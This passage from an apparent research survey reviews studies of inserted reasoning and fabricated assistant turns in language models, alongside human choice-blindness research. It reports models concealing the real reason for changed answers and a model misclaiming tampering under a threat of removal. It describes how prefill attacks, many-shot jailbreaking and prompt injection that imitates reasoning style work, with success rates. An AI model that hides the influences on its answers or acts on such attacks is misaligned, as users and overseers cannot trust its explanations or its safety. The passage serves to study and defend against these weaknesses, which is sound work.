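Scores in this study run from 0.5, when a model fully resists the altered digits, to 1, when it fully adopts them. On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.5. Each problem can score only 0.5 or 1 here, so o1 adopted the wrong digit about a third of the time. There were only six word problems, and R1 stopped without a final answer on three of them. The models caught larger changes more easily, as one would expect if they compare the supplied result with a rough estimate.

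Cui and colleagues pasted the altered reasoning into the user's message and called it the model's "previous thought". The result therefore shows that the model defers to a figure it is given, but not whether that figure would have more influence inside the assistant turn.

Hao and colleagues inserted text into the model's reasoning. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the models nearly always named a particular item. The inserted text was an instruction to leave that item out, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why the item was missing and counted how often it disclosed the inserted reason.

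| | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an insertion, the item appeared more than 99 percent of the time. The inserted reasoning changed the answers, but the models often gave another explanation for the change, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

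The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because the team appears to have asked the follow-up question after all 30,000 generations, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If all of R1's disclosures of the plausible reason came from lists that did omit the item, its rate on those lists was about 63 percent rather than 35. The same correction barely changes the results for extreme reasons.

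Hao and colleagues say that the models conceal the influence. A model can do that only if the inserted reasoning is still in its context when it answers the follow-up, and chat software often drops reasoning from earlier turns. In one disclosure, the model mentions its private thinking section, so it could evidently see the text. The team also found that Qwen3-8B's activations during the explanations aligned with directions for sycophancy and dishonesty. But the reported correlations, 0.56 and 0.41, are the highest among the 50 requests, so they are weak evidence of an intention to deceive. A model trained to give respectable reasons would also leave hatred of humans out of its explanation.

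Some inserted reasoning has much less influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) compares two ways of adding sentences meant to discourage a model from blackmail. Off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or came from another model or context, had almost no effect. On-policy sentences, which the model itself had sampled at that point in its reasoning, had larger effects in a consistent direction. These results may differ from those of Hao and colleagues because an explicit order to omit Einstein leaves little room for interpretation. The model may also have resisted the off-policy sentences by giving little weight to text that didn't fit what came before, without remarking on it.

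An edit can change the reasoning even when the answer stays the same. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting random text often made the remaining reasoning more than 50 percent longer. Paraphrasing the reasoning shortened what followed by about 60 percent in most models. The paper links the shortening to a loss of expressed doubt, which led models to stop early and made them less robust.

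### Which edits models notice

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They edited half of the chains of thought, told the model that its reasoning might have been edited, and asked whether it had been. Accuracy was usually only a little above 50 percent, and often not significantly so, even when they had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models didn't comment on the edits.

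In a separate test, the team told the models that there had been an edit and asked where it was. On the general-knowledge questions, the models found an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest between 42.5 and 89.5 percent of the time. Their accuracy was in the low single digits for a deleted or paraphrased step. The relevance of a sentence mattered more than whether it had been inserted. Detection fell below chance when the team replaced the rainforest sentence with one that was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning.

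Napa and colleagues cite only one earlier study of detection, an informal one on DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, which found a similar pattern. The experimenters removed or added random tokens, removed sentences, and replaced single sentences. Detection rose with the amount of damage but stayed below 50 percent, and sentence removals were among the hardest edits to notice. In trials with an absurd sentence about being a pirate, R1 reported tampering 42.2 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 1.4 percent.

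Deletions are hard to detect because they add no foreign text. If someone cuts the second half of a model's reasoning, the model sampled every remaining token in its original context. The only clue is that the reasoning ends too soon. Cutting a step from the middle leaves a gap, but genuine reasoning often skips steps too, so a gap is weak evidence.

An edit that opposes the model's instructions creates a much clearer conflict. In the earlier study, the experimenters used a system prompt to tell R1 to give harmful medical advice and call out any tampered thoughts. They then inserted a thought about giving accurate and ethical advice. R1 flagged it as tampering 38 percent of the time, with false alarms in 2 percent of controls. Its final answers were still harmful 92 percent of the time. R1 could detect the tampering without knowing its own style because the inserted thought contradicted the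 prompt.

### Recognizing tampering or checking for errors

A model that corrects an inserted mistake may not have recognized that someone inserted it, because it might correct its own mistake in the same way. The ability to correct mistakes and the ability to recognize inserted text lead to different predictions only for some kinds of text.

| Step in the reasoning | Would error checking flag it? | Would recognition of tampering flag it? |
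|---|---|---|
| The model's own, correct | No | No |
| The model's own, wrong | Yes | No |
| Inserted, correct | No | Yes |
| Inserted, wrong | Yes | Yes |

Experiments that insert mistakes fall in the last row, where the predictions are the same. The middle rows are more informative, and their results mostly favor error checking. Models hardly ever detect paraphrased steps, which are inserted but usually correct. R1 also sometimes reported tampering with reasoning that was entirely its own. When the prompt said that the model would be removed if it performed too well, R1 claimed tampering in 20 percent of unedited trials, compared with 0.1 percent under a normal prompt. It had often become confused about which wrong answer to give and mistook the confusion for tampering.

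The reasons models give for correct verdicts support the same conclusion. Qwen3-235B identified a replaced chain of thought because its option labels didn't match the question, and Kimi K2.5 noticed a deletion because the reasoning skipped from option G to option I. Kimi also found one paraphrase because the sentence broke a pattern that the other steps followed, which is a judgment about style, but one that any careful reader could have made.

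Napa and colleagues also gave each model reasoning by other models, some of it edited. The models detected those edits about as well as edits to their own reasoning, which the researchers take as evidence that self-awareness plays no role. But the comparison used only deletions and irrelevant sentences, and knowing one's own style helps little in detecting either. Replacing a model's reasoning with another model's tests recognition more directly, and there too accuracy was often no better than guessing. The Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested did respond to foreign wording in inserted reasoning, so the result may not hold for all models. Napa and colleagues suspect that closed frontier models would do best, but their APIs don't accept inserted reasoning.

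## The human sense of agency and choice blindness

People also explain choices they never made, and sometimes feel that they caused a movement when someone else did. Psychologists call the experience of causing one's own actions the sense of agency. Some trace it to signals in the motor system, and others to an inference from what the person was thinking. There is a similar dispute over whether a model uses a stored intention or works out what it would have said.

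### A predicted sensation and a real one

According to Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000), in *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*, the brain represents the state of the body using two sources: signals from skin and muscles, and the commands it has issued. The comparator model describes how it combines them. When someone reaches for a cup, the motor system sends a command to the arm and keeps a copy, called the efference copy. A forward model uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel like, and the brain compares this prediction with the sensation that arrives. If $u$ is the command, $f(u)$ the predicted sensation and $s$ the actual one, the mismatch is

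$$e=s-f(u).$$

A perfect prediction accounts for everything the movement itself caused, so whatever remains in $e$ must come from outside.

This would explain why people can hardly tickle themselves. In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999) had people move one robot's arm with the left hand while a second robot stroked their right palm. People rated this touch as less tickly and less intense than a touch they hadn't produced. The researchers also delayed the stroke by 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds, so it no longer arrived when the forward model predicted. The stroke felt more tickly as the delay increased, but Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) report in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action* that nobody noticed the delays.

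*Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an older experiment in which Weiskrantz and colleagues used an apparatus to compare active self-tickling, passive self-tickling and tickling by another person. In the passive condition, people felt their hand move but hadn't sent the command to move it. Active self-tickling was the least effective, followed by passive self-tickling and then tickling by another person. The command therefore seems to contribute something that the feeling of the moving hand doesn't.

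It is less clear that the prediction has to be precise. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022) reports that people felt less ticklish when they touched themselves while someone else tickled them, and attributes this to a more general inhibition of touch. But in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* (2019), after exposure to a 150-millisecond delay, people were less likely to judge the delayed touch more ticklish than an immediate one. General inhibition doesn't easily explain this result, but a forward model that had learned to expect the delay would produce it.

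Most of these comparisons happen outside awareness. In another experiment that the 2002 article describes, false feedback on a screen forced people to move their hand well off course to draw a straight line. They drew the line without realizing their hand had taken a different path. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that people notice a mismatch only if it is large, and that they can miss even fairly large ones if the action achieves its goal.

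Illness can also separate a person's intention from the feeling of having acted. Some people with schizophrenia make the movement they intended but feel that an outside force started it. The 2002 article suggests that they have lost awareness of the prediction. In contrast, seeing an object triggers some people with frontal lobe damage to use it, whether or not that makes sense, and they experience the action as intended. When an examiner asks why they did it, they say they thought the examiner wanted them to.

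### A thought that came first

Wegner and Wheatley (1999) argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* that people feel they have willed an action when they interpret their own thought as its cause. This explanation does not rely on motor signals. That interpretation depends on priority (the thought came shortly before the action), consistency (it fitted the action) and exclusivity (the action had no other apparent cause). If someone looks at a tree on a windless day, thinks that a branch is about to move and then sees it move, they may briefly feel that they moved it. The feeling would disappear if they saw someone else shaking the branch.

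Their experiment tested priority. Each of 51 students shared a computer mouse with a confederate, an assistant posing as another participant. They moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small objects, stopped about every 30 seconds and rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100 percent. On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions to stop on a particular object. The student heard the name of that object through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

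Students claimed more intention when they heard the word 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when they heard it much earlier or after the stop. Their ratings at those two timings were in the same range as the 56 percent they gave for stops that the confederate hadn't forced. The words didn't seem to guide the students' movements. On unforced trials, they stopped on average 7.60 centimeters from an object they had just heard named and 7.83 centimeters from one they hadn't, which is not a reliable difference.

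The evidence is weaker than the theory's influence suggests. The effect of timing was significant at the 5 percent level, but the confederate often couldn't force the stop properly, so each timing had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. Many students also searched for the object they had heard named, so they may have been reporting an intention to find it rather than a feeling of having moved the mouse there.

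Exclusivity can lead people to credit others for their own actions. In an experiment by Wegner and Fuller, participants answered easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys while a confederate's fingers rested on theirs. The participants believed they were reading the confederate's muscle movements, but the confederate heard no questions. Participants answered 87 percent of the questions correctly and attributed 37 percent of the influence on the answers to the confederate.

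### Theories that combine the cues

The comparator model explains the feeling that a movement went wrong better than it explains a considered judgment about who caused the movement. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* reports that much of the criticism of the model, including criticism by Synofzik and colleagues, concerns these judgments. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen (2008) therefore proposed a two-level account. At the lower level, the brain weighs several cues, including motor predictions and sensory feedback, to produce a feeling of agency. At the higher level, the person uses beliefs and context to judge who acted.

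One simple way to combine independent cues is to multiply odds. Suppose the odds that a person caused a movement start even, and that the match between the predicted and felt sensation is four times as likely if the person did cause it. If another person's hand on the mouse is five times as likely when that other person caused the movement, the combined odds are

$$1\times4\times\tfrac15=\tfrac45,$$

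or a probability of about 44 percent. With these invented numbers, the context slightly outweighs a good sensory match.

The motor cue can also outweigh the outcome. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement.

### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they are given the option they rejected. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice.

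Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including swaps they mentioned only in the interview afterward brings the total to at most 26 percent. Participants detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. The similarity of the two faces made no difference, even though some pairs looked very different. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

Independent raters found no difference in confidence, emotion or detail between the reasons people gave for swapped choices and for genuine ones. Some reasons for swapped choices mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blond woman, so they can't have described the original choice. Other participants praised a smile while holding a photograph of someone solemn, so part of their original reason had survived the swap. Many more answers were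 too general to assign to either face.

### Did people miss the swap or keep quiet about it?

A participant who notices something odd may not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterward confirmed that the effect was real and that participants hadn't just been afraid to speak, but those interviews also depend on what people were willing to admit.

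Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 64 people pairs of photographs on a computer and swapped the chosen image on 8 of 30 trials. They also measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened more on swapped trials whether or not participants said anything. Participants indicated afterward that they had noticed swaps without reporting them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect swaps but hesitate to mention them.

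The pupil result shows that the swap registered somewhere in the nervous system, but it doesn't prove that the person knew about it. People in the tickling experiment felt the effect of delays they never noticed. The later reports are more direct evidence, but participants identified the swapped trials only after the researchers had told them about the swaps, so hindsight could have influenced their reports. Dividing the trials by what people reported also left small groups. The study makes it hard to treat a participant's silence as proof that they missed the swap, but it doesn't show that every silent participant knew.

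Another objection is that few people care which stranger's photograph they picked. Someone with a weak preference can accept either face and find something nice to say about it. Grassi and colleagues found that how clearly the images differed had a strong effect, whereas the similarity of the faces did not in the 2005 experiment. But *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, which argues that poor memory alone can't account for the effect, cites replications with consumer products, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, where indifference is a less convincing explanation. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that the personal relevance of a choice didn't change the effect in young people.

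### Hearing oneself say another word

Speech gives the comparator model a harder test, because speakers should know which word they are producing. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind et al., 2014) describes a method called real-time speech exchange, in which participants say one word while headphones play a recording of their own voice saying another. If speakers compare what they hear with what they predicted, such a large difference in meaning should make the word seem to come from someone else.

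The team used the method in a color-naming experiment published the same year. With the best timing, about two-thirds of the exchanges went unnoticed. In 85 percent of all unnoticed exchanges, participants thought they had said the inserted word. Lind and colleagues argue that people learn what they have said partly by listening to it. However, the experiment used a Stroop task, in which a printed color word can conflict with the color a person has to name. Saying the wrong word is a plausible mistake in such a task, which may have made the inserted words easier to accept.

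### Where the comparison with language models holds

A language model predicts the next token and then receives the actual token as input, so surprisal resembles the comparator's mismatch between predicted and actual feedback. The other parts of the comparator account fit language models less well.

| Comparator model | Closest counterpart in a language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | The random draw of a token | The draw happens outside the network |
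| Efference copy | None | The sampled token returns only as ordinary input |
| Predicted sensation | Probabilities for the next token | The model computes them before the draw, so they can't depend on it |
| Actual sensation | The token the model reads | An inserted token arrives in the same way |
| Mismatch | Surprisal | It is usually above zero even for the model's own tokens |

The most important difference from humans is that a language model has no efference copy. When a person makes an unusual gesture, the forward model predicts the sensation from the motor command, so the gesture still feels self-made. For a language model, an unlikely token is just as surprising whether the model sampled it or someone inserted it. For the same reason, Weiskrantz's comparison of active and passive tickling has no equivalent in a language model.

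A model also has no bodily feedback to compare with its record of what it did. Frith and colleagues describe two sources of information, but a model reading its own turn has only the tokens and what it computes from them. Inner speech may be a closer human case because it involves no limb movement. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argues that motor prediction can contribute to the sense of agency in inner speech too, but this account still relies on a motor system, which a model lacks.

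People and models are more alike in that both can register a mismatch without reporting it. People found delayed touch more tickly even when they hadn't noticed the delay, and a model's next predictions become less certain after foreign text even if the model doesn't mention an insertion. The similarity is in behavior, and the mechanisms may have little in common.

In Lindsey's forced-word experiment, which resembles Wegner and Wheatley's, injecting a concept made a random word seem intended. The concept had to come before the word and worked best if it matched the word, as Wegner's principles of priority and consistency would predict. But a comparator would give the same result if the injection also made the word less surprising, so the experiment can't show which human theory describes the model better.

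In tests of models, the wording of the question can affect exclusivity by suggesting another cause for the text. G. and Lindsey did this in advance by telling their model that researchers might have written its opening. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 about insertions, it abandoned more of its own answers. Similarly, people with a confederate's fingers on theirs gave the confederate credit for answers that were entirely their own.

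Choice blindness is an imperfect parallel for models that justify inserted answers. Johansson's participants had chosen a photograph, and some still remembered the smile that led them to choose it. A model given a fabricated turn made no choice, so it has no such reason to remember. Wu's version for language models is closer to Johansson's experiment because each model did choose, but its real choice stayed in the conversation, whereas Johansson's experimenter removed the chosen photograph by sleight of hand. Real-time speech exchange is an imperfect parallel for a similar reason. The speaker's mouth has formed the original word, but if software replaces a token before the model reads it, the sampled token leaves no trace in the network.

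A language model's report can resemble a person's without showing that the model has a similar experience. Wegner and Wheatley wanted to explain a conscious feeling and treated people's ratings as evidence of it. A language model has learned from text in which people apologize for slips and insist that they meant what they said, so it can produce either kind of statement whether or not it feels anything.

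## Why fabricated assistant turns weaken safety training

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses a request on its own will often comply if an assistant turn already contains compliant text. How this works depends on where the text is. A prefill supplies the first words of the reply, which usually determine whether the model refuses. With a fabricated earlier turn, the model writes the whole new reply, but the conversation contains evidence that this assistant complies. Dozens or hundreds of such turns also act as examples for the model to imitate.

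These mechanisms can all work without the model believing that it wrote the text, although that belief could add to their effect.

### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned (safety-trained) models with their base models to examine where in a reply the training takes effect. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

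To see what training had changed beyond these openings, the team paired each request with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and had both models read it. At each position $t$, they computed the divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$D_t=D\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, $D_t$ was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted much the same continuation as the base model. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

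Some of the decline could come from the text itself, because both models have few plausible next words in the middle of a sentence. But the models' behavior is consistent with the measurement. As the team prefilled more tokens of the harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on the aligned models rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

The reverse test started the base models' answers with a refusal. Without a prefill, the Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 percent of the requests, respectively. With the most effective of five refusal openings, those rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing only the opening of a response.

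Training has little reason to go further. Write $h$ for the opening of a reply. Then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,h).$$

Suppose a model starts to comply with one harmful request in a thousand and always finishes what it starts, so 0.1 percent of its answers are harmful. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Because only one in a thousand begins with compliance, teaching the model to refuse after such an opening would improve its score by almost nothing. A prefill that supplies the compliant opening raises the harmful rate to 100 percent. Supervised examples usually don't teach the model to refuse at that point either, because people don't normally write answers that start to comply and then refuse. Qi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding such answers to the training data.

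Fine-tuning can also undo safety training at the first few tokens of a response. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its predictions for those tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six update steps.

Later work supports the link Qi and colleagues drew between depth and resistance to prefills. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version. The staged version suppressed the tokens at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models, and models trained with it resisted prefills better. However, a comparison of two training methods can't show that depth alone made the difference.

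A model's activations may still indicate that a response is harmful after the model has stopped refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserts the marker for a new assistant turn partway through a response. The activations at that marker clearly separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and the separation improves as the response gets longer. The signal is much weaker at the tokens of the response itself. This doesn't prove that the model uses the signal to refuse, but it suggests that prefills are so effective because the model continues an open turn and never reaches a new marker, where the signal would be stronger.

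### How well prefills work on recent models

A provider can turn off its prefill feature, but whoever runs an open-weight model controls every token of the model's turn. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 23 prefill strategies with five variants each. An attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges both rated the answer as harmful and the one that graded helpfulness scored it at least 0.8 out of 1.

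| Model | Success of the best single strategy | Success of at least one strategy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct | Over 90% | Near 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74% | Near 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | About 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | At most 25% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | Over 90% | At least 99% |

In the last column, the attacker gets 115 attempts at each request. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Struppek and colleagues therefore also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests, so prefilling can account for only a small part of its score near 100. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently without a prefill, so their results are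 better evidence of the attack's effect.

Whether reasoning protects a model depends on how the model uses it. When the prefill was in its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B usually noted that the request was disallowed and refused. Without a reasoning stage, it had almost no resistance. Skipping the reasoning also lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost every strategy. In the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, successful attacks typically produced harmful content within the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successes because the harmful content was typically well organized, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. The late refusal fits the idea that starting a new stage gives the model another chance to decide.

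Larger models weren't safer. Within most families, success hardly varied with size, and in one Qwen3 series the larger models were more vulnerable.

The shallow-alignment account doesn't fully explain why the content of the prefill mattered so much. Across six recent models, a general statement of willingness to help succeeded with 19.6 percent of requests on average, compared with 47.1 percent when the statement mentioned the subject of the request. The three best strategies averaged between 67 and 74 percent. If a prefill only had to get past the usual refusal words, all of these should have worked about equally well. An effective prefill must also make a harmful answer the likely continuation.

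The success rates are a somewhat uncertain measure of real harm because Struppek and colleagues relied on automatic judges, didn't check whether the answers were factually correct, and mostly used requests for general information that needed little reasoning.

### One earlier turn, then hundreds

After a fabricated turn, the model starts a new reply and can refuse as usual. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a model will still refuse a dangerous request after one or a few made-up exchanges in which the assistant complied with other harmful requests.

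A fabricated turn can still shift what the model expects of the assistant. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this as Bayesian updating. Let $c$ be a persona that behaves in some unusual way, $c'$ the alternative, and $x$ the earlier exchanges. Then

$$\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')}+\log\frac{P(x\mid c)}{P(x\mid c')}.$$

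The first term on the right is the starting expectation, which safety training lowers, and the second is the evidence from the exchanges. In the models the team tested, this evidence grew more slowly than the number of exchanges.

Suppose the odds of a compliant persona start at 1 to 1,000, and n compliant turns multiply them by 10 to the power of √n. With these invented figures, the probability of the persona is about 1 percent after one turn, 9 percent after four, 50 percent after nine and 99 percent after 25. The change looks sudden even though the evidence builds up smoothly.

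Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's yes-or-no answers after up to 128 exchanges that displayed personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They also steered the activations toward or away from each persona, which the formula treats as a change in the starting expectation. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the real answers. The formula therefore describes the behavior well, but this doesn't show that the network performs the same calculation. We also can't infer much from the result about a single fabricated turn in which the assistant has already begun the task it is now asked to continue, because such a turn adds a commitment to the evidence about character.

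The effect of many turns was already known. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled the context with up to hundreds of exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The average surprisal of a harmful answer after $n$ examples followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K.$$

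Here $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ is how fast the model learns from the examples, and $K$ is the level that remains no matter how many examples there are. With the invented values $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$, the surprisal is 10 nats after one example (a probability of 0.005 percent), 2.5 after 16 (8 percent) and 0.6 after 256 (54 percent). An attack can therefore make steady progress long before anyone sees a harmful answer. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

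Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but didn't reduce $\alpha$, and neither did training on examples of the attack itself. In the invented case, doubling $C$ means that the attacker needs four times as many examples:

$$2C(n')^{-\alpha}=Cn^{-\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n'=2^{1/\alpha}n=4n.$$

Harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions followed power laws too, and larger models often learned faster from the examples. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack uses the same mechanism as in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, it will be hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging this useful ability.

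The variety of the examples also mattered. Examples of discrimination alone didn't make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception, but a mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. This is hard to explain if the model only copied the examples. It would be expected if the model inferred a general willingness to comply, since varied examples are better evidence of a general trait.

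### Text that sounds like the model's reasoning

The label on a piece of text is supposed to limit its influence, so a model should treat anything in a user message as coming from the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that style can outweigh the label. When they added text that imitated a model's reasoning to user messages, attack success averaged about 60 percent across six OpenAI models, compared with 0 to 4 percent for the same requests alone. It exceeded 80 percent for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models and ranged from 17 to 52 percent in the GPT-5 family.

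The imitation's success depended much more on its wording than on the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent. When another model rephrased the imitation to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

Ye and colleagues wrapped identical web text in the labels for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They then trained a linear classifier, called a role probe, to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the text was the same for every label, the probe couldn't learn the style of any role. They applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83 percent when there were no labels, and 85 percent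 when everything was labeled as user text. In four models, the probe gave text in a user's style an average probability of 76 to 88 percent of being user text, even when it was labeled as tool text.

The probe scores also predicted which attacks would work. Imitation reasoning scored 79 percent, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68 percent, and the rephrased version scored 29 percent. Among 626 attempts, success rose from 9 percent in the lowest-scoring group to 90 percent in the highest. This comparison mixes original and rephrased text, so any other effect of the rephrasing would contribute to the trend. A second experiment varied only the text around a malicious command on a web page. As the command's "user" score rose, success rose from 2 to 70 percent.

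In a prefill or a fabricated turn, the label matches the claimed role, so there is no role confusion and only the authorship is false. Ye and colleagues' work is more useful for explaining how text outside an assistant turn can gain the same influence. It also shows that a correct label would help little if the inserted text sounded right.

The paper's probe measures whether text has the role of reasoning, which doesn't establish that the model mistakes the forgery for its own thoughts, as the paper claims. Another model's reasoning has the same role, and a reader can recognize it as reasoning without thinking they wrote it. The probe's score might even reflect a prediction that more reasoning will follow, which would be enough to make the model build on the forged conclusion.

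### Does the model need to believe it wrote the text?

The most direct evidence that a model's belief about who wrote a text can affect its response comes from quiz questions. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until each of seven models had answered correctly, then gave it an argument for a wrong option. With no author named, the models abandoned the right answer 48.7 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added a note that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session, the average rose by 7.1 points. The increase ranged from 0.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which already changed 97.3 percent of its answers without the note and so had little room to rise, to 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B.

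Stating who wrote a text can make it more persuasive, but most of the changes happened without such a statement. The main comparison was between a named author and none, so a note crediting another capable model might have had a similar effect. Khullar and colleagues found that statements of authorship had little effect on ratings of code and risky actions, and that the position of the text mattered far more. Neither study measured whether a model complies with a harmful request.

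Several results are easier to explain without assuming that the model believes it wrote the inserted text. Base models continued a refusal that Qi and colleagues had inserted, although nobody had trained them to act as assistants. In-context learning follows a power law on trivia as well as on harmful requests. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels in the made-up dialogues, so that the compliant answers appeared under the user label, the slope of the power law hardly changed. The attack seemed to become more effective, perhaps because safety training had never covered that format.

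The swapped labels don't rule out a role for belief. The experiment used only one task, in which the model learned to insult users. Anil and colleagues also found that unfamiliar speaker labels come to resemble the usual ones inside the network as the dialogue goes on. The model might therefore work out which speaker is the assistant and treat that speaker's words as its own.

If a model gives a harmful answer and then issues a denial, the denial may just be a late refusal, so it doesn't show what the model believed while it was complying.

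A better test would keep the inserted words the same and change only whether the model believes it wrote them. The rows of the following table would together separate belief in authorship from the other explanations, though no single row would be enough.

| Change to the attack | If belief in authorship drives compliance | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| State truthfully that someone else wrote the prefill | Success falls | Success stays the same |
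| Subtract the "self" vector at the inserted tokens | Success falls along with claims of authorship | Only the claims fall |
| Move a compliant opening into a completed earlier turn | Success stays about the same | Success falls, because the model gets a new chance to refuse |
| Attribute the example dialogues to another assistant | The power law becomes flatter | The slope stays the same |

The first test has a confound, because telling a model that an outsider wrote its opening also warns it of an attack. Some trials should credit the opening to a trusted source, such as the developer. If the attack succeeded less often only when the source sounded suspicious, the cause would be distrust, not that the model had stopped treating the opening as its own. The "self" vector needs a similar check, since it may partly represent text that sounds like an assistant. Subtracting it should leave the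 model's refusals of ordinary harmful requests unchanged. A flatter power law in the last test would also be ambiguous, because another assistant's answers are weaker evidence of how this one behaves, regardless of who the model thinks wrote them.

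## Recovering in the middle of a harmful response

Refusals concentrate in the first few tokens of a reply, so a defense against prefills can give the model more chances to refuse later on. Something has to notice that the reply has taken a harmful course, stop it, and put a safe reply in its place. It must also leave harmless replies alone, which gets harder the more often it checks. Suppose software checks a 500-token reply every 25 tokens and wrongly flags harmless text 0.5 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, the 20 checks would stop

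$$1-0.995^{20}\approx 9.5\%$$

of all harmless replies. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and it is the main cost of recovery.

### Training on replies that change course

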